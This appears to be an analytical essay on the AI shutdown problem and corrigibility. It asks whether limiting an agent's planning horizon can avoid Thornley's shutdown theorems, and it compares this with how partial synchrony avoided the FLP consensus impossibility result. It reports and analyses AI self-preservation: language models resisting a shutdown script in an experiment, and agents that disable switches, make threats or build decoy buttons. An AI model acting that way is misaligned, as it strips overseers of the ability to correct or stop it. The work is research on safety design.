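# Short planning horizons as an escape from AI shutdown theorems, compared with partial synchrony

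## The shutdown problem and what it means to limit an agent's horizon

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that people can turn off and that is still worth having. An agent here means a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets three requirements:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
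- It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of that button.
- Otherwise it pursues its goals competently.

The difficulty is in making an agent both competent and reliable about shutting down. A solution that gave up competence would be of little use, since developers could choose to build competent agents instead. Some existing programs pose no problem. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, almost certainly has no information about its off-switch and no means of interfering with it, so whether it shuts down depends only on its operators. The problem begins with agents that have both the information and the means to interfere. Saying that such an agent "wants" or "cares about" something is shorthand, which Thornley allows the reader to replace with the claim that the agent acts as if it did.

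The shutdown problem is part of a wider aim, corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* and listed its requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures, such as the shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds new systems, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

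That last demand is easy to overlook. Soares and colleagues examine a design that compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by being shut down, which removes its simplest motive for keeping people from pressing the shutdown button. But if this agent were writing control software for construction machinery, it would not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command, so the machinery might keep running after the agent itself had stopped.

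Developers may need to correct a system because it generalises badly from its training, because they change their minds, or because they specified the wrong goal, as when a system that aims at users' approval turns out to flatter them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists these reasons and finds that researchers have made little progress since 2015 in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

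### Why an agent has a reason to stay on

Suppose a robot's score is the number of cups of coffee it delivers. It can deliver one cup an hour over a ten-hour day, and its owners intend to switch it off after the third hour. If it leaves its off-switch alone, it delivers three cups. If it spends the first hour disconnecting the switch, it delivers nine. A robot that picks the action with the higher score disconnects the switch, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal, because staying on lets it deliver more coffee. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

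The same calculation applies to any goal that an agent can advance by running longer. Soares and colleagues therefore hold that an agent maximising almost any utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve the problem. With a bonus worth one cup, the robot scores four for complying and nine for resisting, so it still resists. With a bonus worth twenty cups, more than it can score in a full day's work, it has a reason to alarm its owners into pressing the button on a day when they have no plans to switch it off. Thornley's requirements therefore rule out causing the press as well as preventing it.

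In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the argument that an agent with almost any goal would resist shutdown needs further assumptions. Agents may have several goals at once, and some, such as respect for human preferences, can count against self-preservation. If the coffee robot lost ten cups' worth of score for defying its owners, it would leave the switch alone. Soares and colleagues had considered such penalties and distrusted them, because an agent penalized for deception or for blocking the button has a motive to look for methods the penalty's wording does not cover. The two positions are compatible. Thorstad's point weakens any prediction that future systems will resist shutdown by default, but designers still have to install the right goals and know that they have done so.

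Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by spelling out how to comply. Thorstad considers this thin support for fears of catastrophe, which seems fair. But the unfinished problems were only a few steps ahead, so this kind of resistance need not involve any concern for the distant future.

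### Horizon and discount factor

How much the coffee robot gains by disconnecting its switch depends on how far ahead it counts cups. An agent's horizon is the number of future timesteps whose outcomes affect its choices. A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of an outcome for each step of delay. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent at step 1 maximises

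r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is above 0, the weights shrink but never reach zero, so the horizon is technically infinite. Researchers therefore use an effective horizon, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as a stretch long enough to contain all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) sets that fraction at one half, which gives ln(½)/ln γ steps. When γ is 0.95, the effective horizon is about 13.5 steps, and Hutter writes that such an agent will not plan farther than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. When γ is 0.99, it is about 69 steps.

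Discounting is only one way to limit foresight. An agent with a fixed end date gives full weight to everything up to some step m and none to anything later. An agent with a rolling window of H steps gives full weight to the present step and the next H − 1, and the window moves forward with each step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call these "fixed lifetime" and "constant horizon". Under strict one-step myopia, only the present step counts, which is the same as a discount factor of 0 or a window of one step. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short-sighted agents would be safe, calls this "time-limited myopia".

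The table shows how much weight each agent places at steps 1 and 6 on a cup of coffee delivered at step 10.

| Limit | Weight at step k on an outcome at step t | Cup at step 10, seen from step 1 | Same cup, seen from step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | γ^(t−k) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fixed end date, m = 8 | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rolling window, H = 5 | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
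| One-step myopia | 1 if t = k, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

An end date and a rolling window can look alike at the first step. The cup at step 10 never counts under the end date, but under the window it counts fully from step 6 on, so the agent can change its mind about the cup without learning anything new.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can collect a single reward that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 now to 2/3 at the next step, then 3/4, and so on. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next and decides to wait one step. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, so it waits forever and collects nothing. A geometrically discounting agent eventually takes the reward, at the third step if γ = 0.9. Among rules whose weights depend only on the length of the delay, geometric discounting (the formula above) is the only one that never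 produces such reversals. A fixed end date also avoids them, but someone has to choose the date in advance. Lattimore and Hutter add that an agent able to foresee its own change of mind may find it worth giving up some reward now to restrict its later choices. A rolling window could therefore give an agent a motive to get around the window.

All of these limits make the agent less capable. Hutter observes that every horizon is too short for some task; five steps are enough for noughts and crosses, for example, but not for chess.

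### Short-sighted objectives and imposed limits

A robot may fail to plan for tomorrow because its score gives tomorrow's cups no weight. Or its score may count them in full, but an imposed limit keeps the robot from pursuing them, such as a cap on how many moves it can search, a nightly erasure of its memory, or a timer that cuts the power at six o'clock. The robot may behave identically in both cases while the limit holds. If the limit fails, the robot whose score counts tomorrow's cups can use any gap to raise its score, whereas the robot with the short-sighted score still gains nothing from a longer future.

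Chess programs show that an agent with an imposed planning limit can still take later outcomes into account, even when nothing is trying to get around the limit. Many search a fixed number of moves ahead and then, as Hutter notes, add a heuristic reward at the last one, which in effect estimates how promising the position is. Through this estimate, the program's choice of move also depends on its prospects in the rest of the game, beyond the point where the search stops.

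Soares and colleagues argue against relying on barriers, because a smarter-than-human agent might get past restrictions that looked solid to its makers. They compare adding barriers to fixing a toaster design that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to resist shutdown. By that standard, a short-sighted objective is more attractive than a barrier, if designers can produce such an objective.

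That proviso is a serious one. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, in which the training process rewards only immediate results, from myopic cognition, in which the trained system pursues only immediate results. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. An agent with a short-sighted objective can also still reason about the future. *how llms are and are not myopic*, an essay on large language models, uses "value myopia" to mean placing no value on future states, and notes that a model whose objective covers only its next prediction would still model what comes later, because doing so improves that prediction. Foresight can also come from outside the agent. In *MONA* (2025), a training method, the agent optimises only its immediate reward, but part of that reward is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

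### Premises and prices

Limiting an agent's foresight is of interest because of the shutdown theorems, which prove that agents meeting stated conditions will interfere with their own shutdown. Like all impossibility theorems, they are conditional. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Impossibility Results in AI* that such a theorem shows that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim". Any way around the shutdown theorems must therefore reject a premise or weaken the requirement.

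The best-known case in distributed computing shows how easily people forget this. Consensus means getting several computers to settle on one value although some may fail, and Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published an impossibility theorem about it in 1985. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) concludes from that theorem that no consensus algorithm really exists, yet it also describes consensus algorithms as the foundation of working services such as ZooKeeper. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) more carefully treats the result as a theorem about one specific model of a network, not a universal law. Partial synchrony, which *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) describes as the assumption that unpredictable delays will eventually meet known bounds, changes the model, so the theorem no longer applies.

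Designers can always drop some condition of the shutdown theorems, but they need one they can drop without giving up too much. Thornley asks of each condition whether it is feasible to train a useful agent that violates it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, no condition clearly passed both tests. Confidence that an agent will leave the button alone can be no higher than confidence that it violates at least one condition.

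Thorstad instead poses a less demanding version of the shutdown problem. It allows agents to encourage their own shutdown and concerns only situations in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. This narrower goal may be easier to reach, but it doesn't cover an agent that resists correction while doing less severe damage.

There are few explicit comparisons between limits on AI safety and limits in distributed computing. Brcic and Yampolskiy's list of impossibility results relevant to AI draws on logic, control theory, physics and voting theory, but does not include the consensus theorem. Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) does make a comparison, but with a different theorem. It concerns certifying that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended over an unlimited range of inputs. No certification procedure can be at once sound (it never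 passes a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system). One obstacle is that checking such a property exactly is intractable for ordinary neural networks and undecidable for systems that can simulate any computer. The other is that a tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them but differ elsewhere.

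Agarwal compares this trilemma with the CAP theorem. As *The Computer System Trail* explains, that theorem states that a distributed data store cannot guarantee both consistency and availability in a network that may lose messages. Agarwal finds that the two results differ in structure. The certification trilemma has two independent causes, and removing one leaves the other. Even if a mathematical breakthrough made the computation easy, a finite number of tests would still miss some inputs.

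Agarwal then shows what becomes possible when each property is relaxed, an approach closer to partial synchrony. Unlimited time allows exact checks on bounded networks, a restricted range of inputs allows fast and sound certificates within that range, and tolerance for some error allows statistical testing. In a small experiment, a sound verifier certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of a network's safe region but could not certify the whole region. For systems that can simulate any computer, however, Agarwal's first theorem implies that extra time does not help. The analysis concerns what an outside examiner can establish about a system, whereas the shutdown theorems concern what an agent has reason to do, and none of the three relaxations changes the agent's horizon.

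One of Thornley's theorems ties interference with the shutdown button to patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later. Limiting an agent's foresight might therefore avoid the shutdown theorems, much as partial synchrony's timing assumption avoided impossibility results in consensus. No published theorem connects the two fields, so the parallel is a conjecture. It holds only if a short horizon, or a safety guarantee that applies only eventually or for a fixed period, avoids the shutdown theorems and still leaves a useful agent. A capable agent would also have to stay within the limit, a requirement with no counterpart for message delays in a network.

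## How partial synchrony made consensus possible

When a database transaction involves several computers, they must all make the same choice about it: install its results or discard them. If some install and others discard, their records no longer match. This commit problem is one form of consensus. Each computer starts with an input value and must irrevocably output one value. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, list three requirements:

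- Agreement: no two computers output different values.
- Validity: every value that a computer outputs was some computer's input.
- Termination: every computer that keeps working eventually outputs a value.

Validity is there to rule out trivial solutions, such as a protocol in which every computer always outputs 0.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, while termination is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport described the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider formalized it in *Defining Liveness* (1985). If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and the violation cannot be undone. For example, agreement has failed permanently once one computer has output 0 and another 1. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because however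 long the computers have gone without deciding, they may still decide. "Decide within ten seconds" is therefore a safety property, since it is violated once ten seconds pass without a decision. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of a program's runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

### The impossibility result of 1985

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol guarantees agreement, validity and termination in an asynchronous network if even one computer may crash. A protocol is deterministic if a computer's state and the message it has just received determine its next step. A network is asynchronous if there is no limit on how long a message may take or on how much faster one computer may run than another. The computers have no synchronized clocks,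 so they cannot use timeouts.

The other conditions make consensus easier. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, after some finite delay. No computer sends false messages, and at most one stops. The proof requires only that some computer eventually decides, not that every working computer does. These conditions strengthen the theorem, because a task that is impossible under easy conditions is also impossible under harder ones.

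The proof works with configurations, which are snapshots of every computer's internal state and all messages still in transit. A configuration is undecided, or "bivalent" in Fischer and colleagues' terminology, if the system could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on the order of later events. If only one decision remains possible, the outcome is fixed, even if no computer has output anything yet.

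The first step shows that at least one starting configuration is undecided. With three computers, the inputs 000, 001, 011 and 111 form a sequence in which neighbours differ in one computer's input. By validity, 000 leads to 0 and 111 leads to 1. If every starting configuration had a fixed outcome, the outcome would have to change between two neighbours, say from 0 at 001 to 1 at 011. These differ only in the middle computer's input. If that computer crashes before it sends anything, the other two have the same information in both cases and reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption that the outcomes differ.

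The second step shows that the system can always stay undecided a little longer. Take an undecided configuration and any message waiting for delivery. Fischer and colleagues prove that some sequence of events ends with the delivery of that message and leaves the system undecided. Suppose instead that delivering the message always fixed the outcome. Then, for some other single event, delivering the message before it would lead to one outcome and delivering the message after it would lead to the other. If the two events took place at different computers, their order could not matter, since neither affects the other. So they would have to take place at the same computer, and the outcome would depend on which one it processed first.

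If that computer then stops responding, the others must reach a decision without it, since it may have crashed. But it may only be slow, and it may already have processed the two events in either order. One order commits the system to 0 and the other to 1, so the single value the others have decided on contradicts one of the two orders once the slow computer's messages arrive. This contradiction arises because the others cannot tell a slow computer from a crashed one.

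Repeating the second step forever gives an endless run. The computers take turns receiving their oldest waiting messages, and the system moves from one undecided configuration to the next. Every message arrives and every computer keeps working, but none ever decides. As Gilbert and Lynch point out, nothing fails in such a run. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because it means the computers can't simply wait for one another.

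In *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, Gafni and Losa (2023) found the original proof too technical for teaching and gave a shorter one. They compare fault-free runs with runs in which one computer stays silent. They use these to build an infinite run in which, at every round, the decision depends on whether one particular computer's messages get through.

In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, a retrospective on five decades of research, Lynch (2025) recalls at first treating the question as purely theoretical and looking for both an algorithm and a proof that none existed. Some leading researchers had to review the proof several times before they believed it. Lynch had not expected the result to interest engineers, but they were designing commit protocols and arguing informally that these were correct, and the theorem seemed to imply that they must be wrong.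 Fischer and colleagues pointed out that every asynchronous commit protocol has a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one delayed computer can make all the others wait indefinitely.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson did not conclude that the problem was hopeless in practice. Their theorem proves that there is a run in which the processes never reach a decision, but it doesn't establish how often such a run would occur. They ended the paper by calling for models with more realistic assumptions about timing, and for less stringent requirements on solutions.

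### A bound that holds eventually

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) supplied such a model in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time Δ. They weakened this assumption in two ways. In one version, a bound exists but the protocol's designer does not know it. In the other, the designer knows Δ, but it holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time (GST). Before then, messages may arrive late or never.

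Dwork and colleagues describe the task as a game. An adversary names Δ, the designer supplies a protocol, and the adversary then chooses when Δ starts to hold. The protocol has to work whatever the adversary chooses. When Δ itself is unknown, the protocol makes each round of messages longer than the one before, so that the rounds eventually become long enough. Guessing a value for Δ and treating every slower computer as faulty would not work. If the guess were too low, the protocol could soon count all the computers as faulty, and it guarantees nothing about the decisions of faulty computers.

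Taken literally, the model requires the network to behave well forever after the GST, which no real network does. But a protocol that decides within time L after the GST needs good behaviour only for that long. Gilbert and Lynch report later work showing that f + 2 rounds of reliable timing are necessary and sufficient if up to f computers may crash.

Lynch's retrospective describes three ideas behind the 1988 protocol. The first was to give agreement and validity priority over termination. No failure or delay may violate these two safety properties, but termination may wait until the network is stable. The second was to make repeated attempts, each led by a different computer, called the coordinator, which tries to gather enough support for one value. An attempt succeeds if it begins in a stable period and its coordinator is working. The third was locking, which prevents a later attempt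 from settling on a different value if an earlier one led a computer to decide without the others knowing.

The version for crashes tolerates t of them among at least 2t + 1 computers. With five computers t is 2, and every threshold in the protocol is three. Each attempt takes four rounds:

1. Every computer sends the coordinator a list of the values it finds acceptable. A value is acceptable to a computer that holds no lock on a different value.
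2. If some value is acceptable to at least three computers, the coordinator proposes it to everyone.
3. Each computer that received the proposal locks the value, labels the lock with the number of the attempt, and sends an acknowledgment. A coordinator that receives three acknowledgments decides on the value.
4. Every computer announces its locks. A computer gives up a lock when it receives news of a lock on a different value from the same attempt or a later one.

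The computers also attach the input values they know of to every message. They list only those values as acceptable, which ensures validity. They ignore messages that arrive after their round has ended.

### A run with five computers

The computers are named A to E. A and B start with 0, and C, D and E start with 1. The network is unreliable until round 12, and E crashes after round 8. A computer's messages to itself always arrive.

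| Rounds | Coordinator | Events | Locks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A | C, D and E list 1 as acceptable, so A proposes 1. The proposal reaches the others too late. A has one acknowledgment, its own. | A holds 1 (attempt 1) |
| 5–8 | B | Lists from C and D arrive in time. With B's own list, 0 has three supporters, and B proposes it. Only C receives the proposal in time, so B has two acknowledgments. The announcements in round 8 arrive too late. | A holds 1 (attempt 1); B and C hold 0 (attempt 2) |
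| 9–12 | C | Only B's list arrives in time, so C cannot propose anything. In round 12 the network stabilizes and the announcements get through. A gives up its older lock on 1. | B and C hold 0 (attempt 2) |
| 13–16 | D | All four working computers list 0, but only A and D list 1. D proposes 0, receives four acknowledgments in round 15 and decides 0. | A, B, C and D hold 0 (attempt 4) |

In the second attempt C and D can list 0, although they started with 1, because they learned from A's announcement in round 4 that 0 was also an input. At that point 1 would have been an equally good choice for B, because no computer had decided anything and A's lock on 1 had no decision to protect.

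D continues to take part after deciding. In the basic protocol, A, B and C each decide when their turn as coordinator comes, and C is the last, in round 31. Dwork and colleagues prove that with N computers, every working one decides within 4(N + 1) rounds of stabilization. Here that limit is 24 rounds, which ends at round 36. If D also broadcasts its decision, as Dwork and colleagues suggest, A, B and C can decide in round 16.

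The locks would have mattered more if B's proposal had also reached D and B had received all three acknowledgments. B would then have decided 0 in round 7, while the network was still unreliable and the other computers didn't know of the decision. Three computers would hold locks on 0, leaving at most two that could list 1 as acceptable, and a coordinator can propose 1 only if three computers list it. The three locked computers would release their locks only if they learned of a lock on 1 at least as recent as their own. Since B made the only proposal in attempt 2, such a lock would require a later proposal of 1, which no coordinator could make. The other computers might stay undecided for as long as the network remained unreliable, but they could not decide 1.

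Agreement holds even if the network never stabilizes, and the reason doesn't depend on the details of locking. Suppose a protocol solves consensus whenever the network eventually stabilizes, but two computers decide differently in a run where it never does. Up to the point where both have decided, that run is identical to one in which the network stabilizes just afterwards. The protocol would therefore violate agreement in a run where the network does stabilize, which contradicts the assumption that it solves consensus in such runs. The same argument applies to any safety property, because a violation always happens at a definite point and the timing assumption allows any finite amount of trouble beforehand.

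The protection covers only timing. The locking argument relies on a coordinator never sending conflicting proposals in the same attempt. A computer that only crashes will not do this, but a malfunctioning or hostile one might. Dwork and colleagues give separate protocols for such arbitrary behaviour, known as Byzantine faults, and these need at least 3t + 1 computers to tolerate t faulty ones.

### The price, and why engineers pay it

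A synchronous network can reach consensus however many computers crash. Under partial synchrony, any protocol needs a majority to keep working. Suppose four computers could tolerate two crashes, and split them into two pairs, one with inputs of 0 and the other with inputs of 1. Each pair must be able to decide alone, since the other pair may have crashed. If the network delays all messages between the pairs until both have decided, one pair decides 0 and the other 1. By contrast, tolerating t Byzantine faults without digital signatures takes at least 3t + 1 computers in both kinds of network.

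Another drawback is that no one can promise a deadline, because the bound of 24 rounds starts from the GST, and neither the computers nor their users can tell when that is. Dwork and colleagues note a smaller drawback that arises if the network can lose messages before it stabilizes. Any protocol that tolerates a crash then has some run in which a working computer must keep sending messages forever, because it can never confirm that the others have received the decision.

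Engineers accept this trade-off because a late answer usually does less harm than contradictory ones. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of Chubby, which Google's systems use to coordinate access to shared resources. It guarantees consistency whatever the network does, and is as responsive as conditions allow. They consider this design sensible where communication is normally prompt and interruptions are rare, as when all the servers are in one data centre. It would not suit a service whose users need an immediate answer, even an outdated one.

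How well the assumption fits depends on the network. *The Computer System Trail* considers it a good representation of real networks, since most outages end and normal operation resumes. Giridharan, Abraham and colleagues (2024) write in *Granular Synchrony* that sudden delays within a data centre are rare and almost never affect the whole centre at once. Networks between data centres and across the internet mostly behave well, but are open to large fluctuations and attacks. They argue for modelling each link separately, partly because full synchrony is too optimistic and partial synchrony gives up more fault tolerance than it needs to on many networks. They still describe partial synchrony as the model most widely adopted in practice.

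Much of that adoption came through Paxos, Lamport's protocol for keeping copies of a system's data in step. Lynch calls the 1988 paper a precursor of Paxos, which uses the same basic method to reach consensus on each successive update. Paxos can also run attempts concurrently and survive crashes that wipe a computer's working memory. Engineers widely use variants of it, and Lynch counts it among the precursors of blockchain protocols, which let computers with no central authority agree on a shared ledger. When the 1988 paper won the Dijkstra Prize in 2007, the citation credited it with the approach that fault-tolerant systems had followed for two decades, which was to guarantee safety at all times and progress in stable periods. Current work supports this. *HYDRA* (2025), on ordering transactions, and *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025), on blockchains, both adopt the partial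 synchrony model, and the second calls it standard.

### Other ways around the theorem

Partial synchrony gives up the premise that there are no limits on timing, while *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) gives up determinism. In its protocol, computers that see no sufficiently supported value in a round choose their next value by tossing a coin. As long as a majority keeps working, the working computers all decide with probability 1, even against an adversary who knows everything about the system and controls the order in which messages arrive. Endless runs remain possible, but their total probability is zero. The expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of computers, though it stays constant if the number of faulty ones grows no faster than the square root of the total.

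Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) keeps the asynchronous network and adds a failure detector, a component at each computer that lists which others it suspects of having crashed. The detectors may be wrong any number of times. The computers can still reach consensus if, eventually, every crashed computer is permanently suspected by at least one working computer, and some working computer is no longer suspected by any other working computer. In a common implementation, every computer regularly signals that it is alive, and the timeout is lengthened after each false alarm. If the detectors never meet these conditions, the computers may never decide, but they never decide differently. Chandra and Toueg also show that the 1988 timing models are strong enough to support such detectors.

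Dolev, Lynch and colleagues weakened the requirement in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), asking only that computers with numerical inputs end up with values close to one another. Lynch explains that the computers repeatedly discard the most extreme values they receive and average the rest, and that their values converge even in an asynchronous network. Approximate agreement suits clocks and sensor readings, but not database transactions, because the computers must all make the same choice to commit or abort.

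### What made it a good escape

All of these methods avoid the theorem, but partial synchrony was especially useful because it combined four features. A limit on an agent's planning horizon would need corresponding features to be as useful for the shutdown problem.

- The assumption is mild. The designer does not need to know when the network will stabilize, and a single stable stretch long enough for one decision is sufficient. It still had to be the right assumption. Earlier work by Danny Dolev and others had shown that a bound on message delays does not help if there is no bound on the computers' relative speeds, and the reverse.
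- The assumption is usually true. Stable periods are the normal condition of a working network, and operators can measure delays before relying on them.
- No party in the system gains by breaking it. The adversary who chooses the delays is a device for considering the worst case, and *The Computer System Trail* states the model's rule for it plainly: it must eventually let the network stabilize. A congested router has no stake in the outcome. This feature is weaker on public networks that carry money, where an attacker may profit from delay and nothing obliges the attack to end.
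- Safety survives when the assumption fails. An attacker who can only hold up messages might stop the computers from deciding for a week, but could not make two of them decide differently.

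## Where the shutdown theorems depend on patience

The impossibility theorem for consensus has one premise about timing, which partial synchrony weakens. The shutdown theorems have no single timing premise in common. Some apply only to agents that value the distant future about as much as the present, while others apply to any agent that looks one step ahead. A designer who hopes to avoid these theorems by shortening an agent's planning horizon therefore has to check each one separately.

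### The First Theorem: one step of foresight

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that is in a position to influence its shutdown button. The agent has three actions:

- Leave: it leaves the button alone and expects someone to press it at the next step with probability g.
- Prevent: it tries to stop the press, which lowers the probability to f.
- Cause: it tries to bring about the press, which raises the probability to h.

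If the shutdown button is pressed, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it keeps running. Its choice affects only the probabilities of these two outcomes, not what follows either one, so it loses nothing by interfering. All the probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so the theorem also covers an agent that overestimates its ability to interfere.

An uncertain prospect, in which each possible history of states and actions has some probability, is called a lottery. The theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions:

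1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in which of the three actions it took. It may still care whether anyone presses the button.
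4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: shifting probability between two prospects that the agent considers equally good makes no difference to it.
5. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

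Such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the future in which someone presses it.

The proof first uses the third and fourth conditions to simplify the choice. The unpressed futures that follow Leave, Prevent and Cause differ only in what the agent did to the button, so the agent considers them equally good. The same is true of the three pressed futures, so the proof can treat the outcomes as one unpressed future, U, and one pressed future, P. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Prevent as a lottery that gives U with probability 1 − f, Leave as one that gives U with probability 1 − g, and Cause as one that gives U with probability 1 − h. If the agent prefers U to P, Better Chances implies that it ranks the actions by how likely they make U, with Prevent first. If it prefers P to U, the ranking reverses.

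Suppose that f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and that a coffee robot expects to deliver ten more cups if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. An agent that maximises expected cups scores Prevent at 9, Leave at 5 and Cause at 1. If it discounts so steeply that it values the ten cups at only a tenth of a cup, the scores become 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01, and it still chooses Prevent. Because interfering has no downside here, even a slight preference is enough to make the agent interfere. The theorem therefore applies at any discount factor above 0, as long as the two futures still differ in discounted value.

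A strictly myopic agent meets all six conditions but avoids the conclusion. It can predict the next step as well as any other agent, but it is indifferent between U and P because they are identical up to the end of the present step and it gives no weight to anything later. This is a better escape than violating Backward Induction or Better Chances. Thornley observes that an agent that could not think even one step ahead would be hard to make useful, and he regards Better Chances as a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty.

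However, indifference doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave the button alone. An agent with three equally good actions may take any of them, so designers would want interference to carry at least a small immediate penalty.

The escape also depends on how designers assign rewards to steps. Suppose the coffee robot sets out with a cup at step 1 and hands it over at step 2. If the designers count that cup as the reward for step 1, even a one-step agent has a reason to be running at step 2. Strict myopia avoids the First Theorem only if the reward for the one step the agent cares about is settled before a shutdown can affect it.

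### A shutdown request as evidence

Designers could instead target the third condition by training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. This aversion could have loopholes like those Soares and colleagues feared in penalties, since a capable agent could make threats, enlist other agents or build a decoy button. Thornley adds that engineers would not know whether the agent had learned to dislike interference in general or only the methods they had trained against. The aversion might also be too weak, so that it holds throughout training but fails when the agent meets an unusually large opportunity.

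Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out an important event, the request to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk but drop it when its owner says so. Its preference without a command is a poor guide to what it will do after one. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

The request makes a press more likely, and it is also evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent carries on. An agent that cares about the outcome may then prefer to be off. The theorem still applies to this agent, but now implies that it will choose Cause. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem forbids that choice, while Thorstad's permits it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an agent learns from people's behaviour what they want it to pursue, uses the same idea.

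The request also becomes part of the history. An agent that respects human preferences will not be indifferent between a history where it defies a request and one where it complies, so it violates the third condition without being short-sighted.

Both arguments assume an agent that already cares about human preferences or about the harm people are warning of. If a robot cares only about cups of coffee, it learns from a shutdown request that its owners are about to switch it off, and so has a reason to act quickly. Thorstad accepts that a defender of the theorem could assume an agent this indifferent, but asks for an argument for that assumption. An agent may often fail to do what people want and still care enough to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This point, like Thorstad's point about agents with several goals, weakens predictions of disaster more than it helps designers, because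 Thornley's doubts about training also apply to training agents to respect human preferences.

The argument from evidence also works poorly for agents with short horizons. A strictly myopic agent places no weight on tomorrow, so a warning about what will happen then gives it no reason to stop. Respect for people's preferences could still restrain the agent if it counted defying them as bad at the moment it did so.

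### The Second Theorem: ranking short and long futures

The First Theorem assumes that the agent prefers one of the two futures. Thornley's Second Theorem concerns how often a useful agent will have such a preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or likes both equally. Under these conditions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other.

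Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory may be short, ending in an early shutdown, or long, and in either case it may discover 0 to 5 facts. Among trajectories of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 2. It prefers a long trajectory with 3 facts to a long one with 2, so it must also prefer the long trajectory with 3 facts to the short one with 3. By the same reasoning, the agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and must have a preference in at least 30.

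The First Theorem implies that the agent will interfere whenever the button determines which trajectory of such a pair the agent gets. Thornley concedes that the example is neater than any real case, since a useful agent need only generally prefer more facts. But an agent that makes many distinctions among futures of the same length will still make many between futures of different lengths.

This theorem has no condition on patience. A discounting agent gives less weight to facts it will discover later, but it still prefers five facts to four, so the argument applies to it unchanged. A strictly myopic agent also meets all three conditions, but it violates the assumption that the agent ranks trajectories by their facts. If all the discoveries lie in the future, it is indifferent among all twelve trajectories. If they all take place at the present step, it has a preference in 30 of the 36 pairs,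 but a press at the next step cannot change what it discovers now, so these preferences give it no reason to interfere.

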